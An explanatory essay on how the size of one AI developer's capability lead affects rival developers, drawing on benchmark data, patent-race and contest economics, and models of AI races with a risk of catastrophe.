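# How Large Capability Leads Affect Competition Between Frontier AI Developers

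## What a capability lead is and why its size might matter

A capability lead is how far one AI developer's best model is ahead of the best rival model. Several companies compete to build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most new models match or slightly surpass one a competitor already has. A few have been far ahead at release. People who study this competition disagree about the effects of a large lead. It might push rivals to work faster or persuade them to give up, and the leading company might use the extra time to work on safety or to get further ahead.

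The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Companies do not release everything they build, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can lag behind the true one.

### How companies build and release a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a company first collects and cleans an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from this data by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, testing it until it meets their specifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process and puts the cost of developing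 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most users use the finished model through an app. Software companies rent access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's computers. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. These models are called open-weight, and their developers cannot recall them. A company can also keep a model for its own staff, in which case outsiders know very little about it.

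In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two commentators writing eight days apart both called the contest a two-horse race, but they disagreed about which two companies were in it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, chose Anthropic and OpenAI based on model scores and revenue. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, chose Anthropic and Google based on access to capital, which pays for chips and data centres. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion around its stock market debut, and Google has its own chips, cloud business and vast customer base.

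Meta and SpaceX, the maker of the Grok models, have been trying to catch up with these three. A Meta employee quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said in August that the company still felt behind. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026) counted in *Patience on AI* as Meta's first frontier model. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish leading open-weight models.

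### Margin, duration and visibility

The word "lead" covers three separate facts: how far ahead a model is, how long it stays ahead, and whether anyone outside the company can use it.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a useful measure of the size of a lead. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides a rough way to convert points into time. Epoch's average gap between closed and open-weight models, 8 points, equals about four months, or about two points a month.

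Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about two and a half months of progress at Mozilla's rate. Yet by 26 November Parekh reported the two companies' best public models tied at about 174, so the lead had lasted less than three weeks, presumably because OpenAI's next model was nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out. Expressing a lead in months of progress describes its size but does not predict how long a rival will take to close it.

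The margin also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1, and a record score in mathematics. On software engineering, Astra was three points behind, so a buyer of coding tools would have considered a different model the leader. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it for particular benchmarks.

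A lead's duration is easier to measure than its margin. Epoch AI counts the days from the release of a top-scoring model to the release of the next one that beats it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and the leaders that followed it up to June 2026 lasted a median of about seven weeks. Even a slightly higher score ends a model's lead, so a model can lead for a long time by a small margin if its rivals are slow, or briefly by a large one.

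Visibility is the hardest of the three to establish. A tie on the public index does not rule out an internal lead, which is an advantage a company holds in models it uses but has not released. OpenAI has published a chart of an internal measure of how well its models predict text, on which lower is better. Parekh read the values as about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.73 for an unreleased model. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and its public predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.78. A company can also take a middle course, restricted release, and give a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

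The effect of a capability lead depends partly on who knows about the model and who can use it. Customers can only switch to a model they can buy, but rivals may respond to an announcement alone if they believe it. A model that nobody outside the company has heard of can still help the company's researchers, but it gives competitors no reason to change their plans.

### Catch-up lag and diffusion

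Another measure of a lead is the catch-up lag, the time between when any model first reaches a level of capability and when a given rival, or class of rivals, reaches it. Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

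Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for Kimi, but this runs from the date of the score it matched to 3 December, 29 days after Kimi's weights came out. The catch-up took 64 days. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer. Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

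Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. One route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is inexpensive and works to some extent even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Because it requires an existing model to learn from, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art. A follower can use distillation to narrow the gap with the leader but needs other methods to overtake it.

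### Two imagined releases

Suppose the best public model scores 174 and another company releases one that scores 174 or 175. This is an incremental release, meaning one that matches the best rival model or only slightly passes it. If the new model instead scores 186, and the best public score rises by two points a month, the new model is six months ahead.

The company with the incremental release has almost no room for delay. If it had spent two more months on testing, it would probably have been behind at release. The company with the 186 could have spent the same two months and still led by about four months, provided no rival had a similar unreleased model, which it may not know.

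The size of a lead may also affect whether customers switch models. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that several business leaders said their technology teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. A one-point improvement gives them little reason to switch, but a twelve-point improvement might, if it shows up in the work they care about and the price is acceptable. Rivals who lose those customers then have to decide whether to rush to release what they have, spend more on a better model, or compete on price.

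### What a large lead might do

A large lead may speed rivals up. The leader's release shows them that the capability is achievable and that people will pay for it, and their managers can use this evidence to seek investment. Fear could have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and argues that this worry could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. If this is right, rivals should increase spending and shorten testing more after a large jump than after a small one.

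A large lead may instead slow followers down. Economists who study research races have long described a discouragement effect, in which a follower far behind reduces its effort or leaves because it no longer expects to win enough to cover its costs. Much depends on what second place is worth. A distant follower should stop if the winner takes the whole market, but it has good reason to continue if customers switch freely and several companies can make money. Axios found many in the industry betting on the latter.

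A capability lead could give the leading developer time for safety work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A firm can race by developing at full speed, or pace by deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. In the paper's pacing strategy, the leader develops until it is a chosen distance ahead, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. A bigger lead allows a longer pause before the follower catches up.

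A head start can give the leader time to pause, but the leader may prefer to use that time to extend its lead. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the further the firm can get before its rival can respond, and the more it gains by breaking away from a shared slowdown.

There are also two views of incremental releases. One is that they change very little, because rivals expected something similar and were already working on their own next model. The other is that a steady run of them keeps every developer at full speed, because when the leaders are only weeks apart, a company that pauses loses its place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". On the second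 view, a close contest is more dangerous than a lopsided one, though someone who expects large leads to frighten rivals into cutting corners would conclude the opposite.

Several of these predictions could hold at once. A jump by the leader might spur the second-place company, which believes it can catch up, and discourage the fifth-place one. If these responses cancelled out, an industry average would show no effect.

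### Why cause is hard to establish

GPT-4 led for 352 days in Epoch AI's data, more than three times as long as the next-longest run, so any claim about very long public leads since 2023 rests on a single example. That lead began just after ChatGPT had made the field famous, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the fame.

Rivals also start planning their models before the releases they seem to be responding to. Pre-training alone can take months, and a company must first secure chips and prepare data. A competing model that appears eight weeks after a big release was almost certainly in training before that release. In those eight weeks, the rival could still change its release date, price or amount of testing, so a quick reaction is more likely to show up there than in the model's capability. A change in research budgets might take a year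 or more to show.

Computing power and spending were rising in any case. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. It puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that triples its spending in the year after a rival overtakes it might therefore have done so anyway. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity worldwide have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a roughly sixfold surge in 2023. That surge came in the year of GPT-4's long lead, which is consistent with the idea that a large lead spurs rivals on, but it is equally consistent with a response to the ChatGPT boom.

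Signs of caution also have competing explanations, since developers can slow down without any change in anyone's lead. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" and that his company had paused its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted both the statement and the pause.

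Public leads are also hard to study because leaders choose when to release their models. A company that holds back a strong model for three months may appear to have a smaller lead than one that rushes out a weaker model, so the size of a public lead partly results from the caution or haste that researchers want to explain. Mathematical models and laboratory games avoid this problem because the researcher sets the size of the lead and holds everything else fixed, but the players in them are much simpler than companies.

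## Economic models of innovation races

Economists began building detailed models of research races around 1980, mostly with patents in mind. In these models, several firms look for the same discovery, and the first to make it takes the reward. In several of the earliest, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending. Past research gives it no advantage, so no firm can be ahead. Models with leaders and followers came a few years later. In most of them, a large enough lead reduces effort, but they differ a lot on how large the lead has to be and on whether the follower quits or only slows down.

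### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) sets out three models of a race between two equally capable firms. In the simplest, both firms pay the same running cost for research, and each becomes more likely to make the discovery the longer it works. One firm starts slightly earlier. The prize is big enough to cover one firm's research costs, but not those of two firms that both continue until the discovery. Under these assumptions, the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start.

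The reasoning works backwards from a later point in the race. Both firms lose money early on, when a discovery is unlikely. Each has a break-even point, a level of experience beyond which continuing is profitable even if the rival continues too. The firm that started first reaches its break-even point first and will not leave the race after that. The second firm, which has not yet reached its own break-even point, would then face a loss and have to quit. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for the research before that point. Discovery is partly luck, so the second firm might have won, but the chance does not justify the cost of the research.

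This result holds only if the follower can never overtake the leader in accumulated experience. The other two models allow overtaking, which economists call leapfrogging. In one, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final design. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage can reach the second before the leader does, and the former leader may then quit. The follower drops out at the start, stays in the race until a set time, or stays throughout, depending on the costs and the odds.

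In the third model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. A leader that advances only one step may find at the end of the period that the follower has caught up. When the firms are level and the finish is not too far off, both advance two steps per period. A follower one step behind sometimes advances two steps and sometimes quits. A follower two steps behind always quits, because it would still be behind at the end of the period even if it advanced two steps, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

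In this model, a bigger prize makes close rivals compete for longer, but it does not bring back a follower that is two steps behind. A shorter delay in seeing a rival's progress reduces the lead needed to end the race, because the leader can respond before the follower gets close. Secrecy about progress therefore keeps followers in the race.

### Effort when rivals are close

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race without luck. Two firms with full information take turns deciding how much progress to pay for, and the first to cross the finishing line wins. Usually one firm is so well placed that the other spends nothing, and the winner proceeds as if it had no rival. If the two start close together, whichever moves first makes one large effort to get far enough ahead that the other gives up. A firm that is further from the finish can still hold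 the stronger position if it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress at lower cost.

Applied to patents, the model implies that potential competition may be "of little or no consequence" to a leading firm. This counts against the idea that rivals push a leader to keep innovating, because in the model a rival that cannot credibly catch up does not affect the leader's pace.

Adding luck makes the outcome less abrupt. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) shows that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap between them narrows. It proves this for a race in which only the gap matters and, under certain conditions, for a more complicated one. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), solves a race of the simpler kind, a tug-of-war won by the first firm to get a fixed number of stages ahead. More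 effort makes a firm likely to finish its next stage sooner, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The table sets the effort of two level firms at 100.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader finishes the next stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 stage | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 stages | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 stages | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

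A one-stage lead halves the follower's effort and leaves the leader's unchanged. With a three-stage lead, both make almost no effort, because the leader will probably win whichever of them completes the next stage, so completing it is worth little to either. The follower's reduced effort is known as the discouragement effect.

Vickers acknowledges that few real competitions are tugs-of-war, so he also modeled a race with a fixed number of stages. In this race, effort depends on how close the firms are to the finish as well as on the gap between them, and being close to a rival raises effort most when both are near the finish. Each firm's effort is again set to 100 when both have one stage left. If one firm has two stages left instead, the leader's effort is 57 and the follower's is 38. If it has three left, the figures are 25 and 10. When both firms have three stages left, each one's effort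 is only 45.

The follower may also change the kind of research it does. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-takes-all race in which firms can choose a safe or a risky research method. Until the lead becomes substantial, a follower uses the risky method, however low its average return, because it might catch up that way. After that, it drops out. The leader sometimes takes the risky method too, when the follower is close to giving up and one more large advance could make it quit. A follower's shift to riskier research would not be visible in its budget alone, because it could spend the same amount while moving money from reliable improvements to risky projects.

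### Neck-and-neck firms and the inverted U

A patent race ends when one firm wins, but *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which firms innovate repeatedly. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one technological step apart. The gap never exceeds one step because whenever the leader advances, the follower automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology. The follower also has some chance of drawing level by copying, even if it spends nothing on research. The leader makes a profit and the follower makes none. Level firms earn more if they avoid undercutting each other, so the model measures competition by how far they fail to do so.

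Fiercer competition leads level firms to do more research and followers to do less. Level firms earn little when they compete hard on price, so they have more to gain by pulling ahead. The paper calls this the escape-competition effect. A follower that catches up becomes a level firm, and fierce competition makes that position less valuable, so the follower has less reason to try. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

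The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many industries are level, meaning that their firms have similar technology. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition raises innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and followers have little reason to catch up, so most industries are uneven and more competition lowers innovation. As competition increases, innovation can therefore rise and then fall, in an inverted U.

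Aghion and colleagues found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. The curve peaked near the typical level of competition. The shape held when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. Measuring innovation by research spending gave a similar curve, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

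The model relates innovation to the intensity of price competition, not to the size of a lead, so it does not show that a medium-sized lead is best for innovation. Its relevance to leads is that the same competitive pressure can spur a firm that is level with its rival and discourage one that is behind. The model is less useful for studying leaders. It assumes that followers would automatically copy each advance, so leaders could not widen the gap and do no research. This assumption is a poor description of companies at the AI frontier.

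### A worked contest

A simple model called a Tullock contest shows how a lead can either discourage or spur spending. Two firms compete for a prize worth V. The leader spends x, the follower spends y, and each unit of the leader's spending counts k times as much as the follower's. The leader wins with probability kx/(kx + y). *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that the classic patent-race model is strategically equivalent to the Tullock contest when firms are patient.

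A firm's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its spending. To maximize it, each firm spends until one more unit of money adds exactly one unit to its expected prize. For the leader this means V × ky/(kx + y)² = 1, and for the follower V × kx/(kx + y)² = 1. Both can hold only if x = y, so each firm spends kV/(1 + k)². The general formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the same answer.

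| Prize (V) | Leader's advantage (k) | Each firm spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 |
| 300 | 4 | 48 | 80% | 192 | 12 |

With the prize fixed at 100, a larger lead lowers spending on both sides. But if the leader got ahead by building something that showed the market to be worth 300, each firm spends 48 at k = 4, almost twice what they spent when they were level and thought the prize was worth 100. The larger prize doesn't improve the follower's odds, but it makes spending more worthwhile.

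The larger the lead, the more it must raise the firms' valuation of the prize for spending to increase. At k = 4, spending rises above the original 25 only if the firms come to value the prize at more than about 156. At k = 9, the threshold is about 278. Predicting how rivals will react to a large jump therefore requires knowing both how far it leaves them behind and how much it changes their estimate of the market's value.

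The contest also assumes that a follower always has some chance of winning. In Fudenberg and colleagues' step-by-step race, a follower two steps behind cannot catch up, and no increase in the prize will make it compete. A revelation about the market can spur only firms that think they could still catch up.

Evidence from professional sport supports the contest model's prediction about the weaker competitor, but not about the stronger one. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) examines 4,776 darts matches, in which the draw partly randomises who meets whom and players cannot physically interfere with each other. As the skill gap widened, the weaker player did worse, even at moderate gaps. The stronger player did slightly better instead of easing off, possibly because favourites feel more pressure in close matches.

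Golf is the best-known example of discouragement, but it is weaker evidence. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, found that golfers scored about 0.8 strokes worse over a tournament when Tiger Woods was playing. *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014) re-examined this result and found no such effect after correcting what it called a flaw in Brown's design. In any case, a darts player or golfer cannot respond to a strong opponent by raising more money, which is among the first things an AI company might do.

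### How well the models fit AI

Some people expect the AI race to reach a decisive point, but nobody knows where that point is or whether it exists. In Vickers's model of a race with a fixed number of stages, firms try hardest near the end. If AI companies disagree about how near the end is, a company that thinks the end is close should work harder than a rival that has an equally good AI model but expects decades of ordinary competition.

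If the race has no end, how hard rivals compete depends on how long an advantage lasts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies rivals that meet in a series of contests. It attributes discouragement to early wins that keep counting in later contests. When dominance is temporary, the rivals together spend almost the full value of the prize. Most public AI leads since GPT-4's have lasted weeks, which is closer to the temporary case. That could change if a leading model gave its developer a lasting advantage in building the next one.

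Vickers's thesis also covers a sequence of patents, where the outcome depends on how firms compete for customers. If they compete fiercely on price, the firm with the better technology wins every new patent and becomes increasingly dominant. If competition is milder and each innovation is modest, the trailing firm tends to win the next one, and the lead changes hands. The frequent changes at the top of the AI rankings resemble the second case. However, the model has only two firms, and they bid for each innovation with no uncertainty about who will succeed.

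Knowledge also leaks from leaders to followers. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines whether extra effort by the firm investing more makes its rival's effort more or less productive. The answer depends on patent protection, how easily a product can be reverse-engineered, and how far knowledge spreads. Distillation is a clear case of a leader's work making a follower's more productive, because a stronger leading model gives the follower better outputs to train on.

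Leaks can also lead followers to do less research, as the formulas in Aghion and colleagues show. Suppose that a leader keeps half of its revenue as profit and firms that are level with each other make none. Without free copying, a level firm innovates at a rate of 1 per unit of time and a follower at 0.41. If followers can also catch up for free at a rate of 0.5, those research rates fall to 0.62 and 0.16. The follower does less than half as much research but catches up faster overall, at 0.66 instead of 0.41. When an open-weight model matches a leading score within about two months, as Moonshot's did in November 2026, the short lag may reflect more material to copy rather than more effort by its developer.

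The runner-up in AI still earns money, unlike the loser of a patent race. Suppose that in the contest above the winner receives 100, the loser receives 40, and k = 4. Only the difference of 60 now depends on winning, so each firm spends 9.6 instead of 16. The follower's expected profit rises from 4 to 42.4. If it also had to pay a fixed cost of 20 to stay in business, it would leave the winner-takes-all contest but remain in this one. Income for the runner-up can therefore keep more companies in the race while reducing how much each spends trying to win.

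That assumes the runner-up's income is safe. An AI company that stops improving its models may soon have nothing customers want, so it may have to keep spending just to hold second place. Fudenberg and Koh's economic model of AI development is closer to this case, because its firms earn continuing profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Development itself costs nothing in the model, so, leaving aside the shared risk of disaster that the paper adds, a firm that falls behind still earns more by improving and has no reason to quit.

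The last big difference between the patent-race models and real AI companies is money. Firms in the models have no budget limits and continue as long as the expected reward covers the cost. A real company can run out of cash while its research is still worth doing, unless investors or a rich parent company step in. Outside funding therefore brings AI companies closer to the models in this respect, but it makes the investors' view of the prize as important as the managers'. After a rival's breakthrough, investors might decide that the market is worth 300 and give a follower more money, or they might back the leader instead. Some AI companies that fell behind have left the frontier, while others have spent more.

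In the patent-race models, a firm quits because it can see that it is too far behind. AI companies see little of each other's unreleased work, so a company that is two steps behind may keep spending because it believes it is level. A company may also give up after seeing a rival's release, even though its own unreleased model could have matched it.

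## Models of AI races with a risk of catastrophe

A firm in a patent race can at worst lose money. Several models of AI development add the possibility of a disaster that would hurt everyone, including the winner, and that becomes more likely when developers hurry. In these models, a lead can help its holder win and also gives it time to work on safety. The models differ on when a leader would use the time for safety and how a follower would respond.

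### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

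A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The best team always wins, and its level of safety is:

s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

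The formula comes from comparing the second team's options. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the lead is 0.6, the chance falls to 25%, and with a lead of 0.8 or more it is zero. Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same formula to study a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits. Sharing the profits lowers the effective enmity. If the winner gave away half, and firms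 considered those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.8 would fall to 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then choose safety of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

Adding teams makes disaster more likely, because the leading team usually has a closer rival when more teams compete. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

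Information about capabilities also increases the risk. If two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, there is no risk when neither team knows any capability, including its own, because both take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. When both are public, all of the risk comes from races with leads of less than 1, because a leader that knows it is at least 1 ahead takes full precautions.

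This is the simplest argument for large leads, but the model leaves out time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends, so a leader cannot use its lead to get further ahead and a follower cannot react to the leader's caution.

### A leader that can pause

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do so voluntarily. In their model, two firms choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed.

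Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, can increase with that firm's distance above the threshold but does not depend on the less advanced firm's capability. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

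In the pacing strategy, the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the threshold until either safety or the follower catches up. A firm that is behind always races. When both firms are at the threshold, they advance at speed g and stay on the threshold.

In this example, time is in years and capability is in years of full-speed development, with g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.25. The firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.1 a year without any risk, and the present value of those profits is 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.67 times a firm's current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year, but they face a hazard, assumed here to be constant. This reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + hazard) times current annual profit.

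| Hazard per year | Value of both racing | Value of both pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | Either racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

The two middle columns compare what the firms would earn if they acted together, but a firm that slows down alone may not get the value of pacing. The firms' choices therefore depend on the equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 here. The values of pacing and racing are also equal at this hazard. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, or 0.15. Between 0.10 and 0.15, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they may still end up racing.

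These cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. Staying on the threshold for two years gives up one year's worth of capability and, at a hazard of 0.12, avoids 0.24 of accumulated hazard. If both firms slow down, each loses 0.3 in profit growth from its own slower progress and gains 0.1 from its rival's. The net loss of 0.2 is less than 0.24, so slowing down is worthwhile. If the rival will keep racing, a leader that slowed down would lose the full 0.3, which is more than 0.24, so it keeps racing too.

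Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.8, pacing would be an equilibrium at hazards of 0.04 or more, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at hazards above 0.06. Greater patience can also favour pacing, but only if the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the higher risks later in a race.

A larger lead gives the leader more time before its rival catches up, but it can also make the leader less willing to slow down. Suppose the leader in the example above is on the threshold and has a hazard of 0.12 if it races. At half speed, it could stay ahead for two years with a one-year lead, or four years with a two-year lead. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a one-year lead, slowing down is worth 6.12 times the leader's current annual profit and racing is worth 5.88 times. With a two-year lead, slowing down is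 worth only 5.75 times, so the leader races.

The reward for slowing down is the safe, shared growth that begins once the firms are level. A leader with a bigger lead has to wait longer for that reward and gives up more of an advantage to get it. In this example, the leader won't slow down if its lead exceeds about 1.6 years. When the hazard is above 0.15, a leader on the threshold slows down no matter how far ahead it is. A leader well above the threshold may race anyway, because it would lose too much growth during a pause long enough for safety to catch up, and would be exposed to the hazard throughout.

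That last problem disappears if the danger comes from developing AI rather than from having it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes this, so a firm that stops, which it must do permanently, faces no further risk and keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then have good reason to do the same. But in a version of the model where firms suspect that their rival might be the kind that never stops, enough suspicion makes both race until disaster strikes.

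### Hidden progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent hidden progress as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival.

A firm that secretly abandons shared pacing and goes from half speed to full speed gains half a year of lead for every year before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead. In the worked example, with a hazard of 0.12, firms can sustain pacing if rivals detect secret racing within about 3.2 years. At 0.11 the limit is about 1.4 years, and at 0.10 even a very short delay in detection is too long. At 0.15 or above, firms can sustain pacing however long detection takes, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even in secret.

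Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models, because this would shorten the delay. It would also reveal how far ahead the leader really is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, revealing this is dangerous when the lead is small.

### The reward for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge grows over time, so labs have more of it at each level of capability if takeoff is slower.

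The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If one of three labs is a year ahead of the other two, it wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

In the main scenario, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. It would almost halt capability research, reducing it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

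Racing labs go faster than they would if they acted as a group, for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the risk its research creates, because it ignores the losses to the other two. Each also gains by taking the prize from its rivals, which doesn't benefit the labs as a group. Gan measures these incentives by how much an extra month of delay must reduce risk, defined as the sum of the monthly hazards, before a lab accepts it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, compared with 0.0025 for the group, and the contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's figure.

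In the model, labs race faster when a head start is worth more. If a head start were worth twice as much, they would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe would rise to 81%. If it were worth half as much, the takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

If every lab published all its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, so working faster would not improve a lab's chance of winning. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the whole risk that its work adds. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real open releases fall well short of full, immediate sharing because they usually come after a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what domestic labs publish.

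If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. In this model, safety audits without a speed limit, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, would not slow the labs.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and set the importance of arriving early so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and uses the model to calculate how much slower development would be under a common rule. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest for the prize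 accounts for less of the difference. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%, although those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

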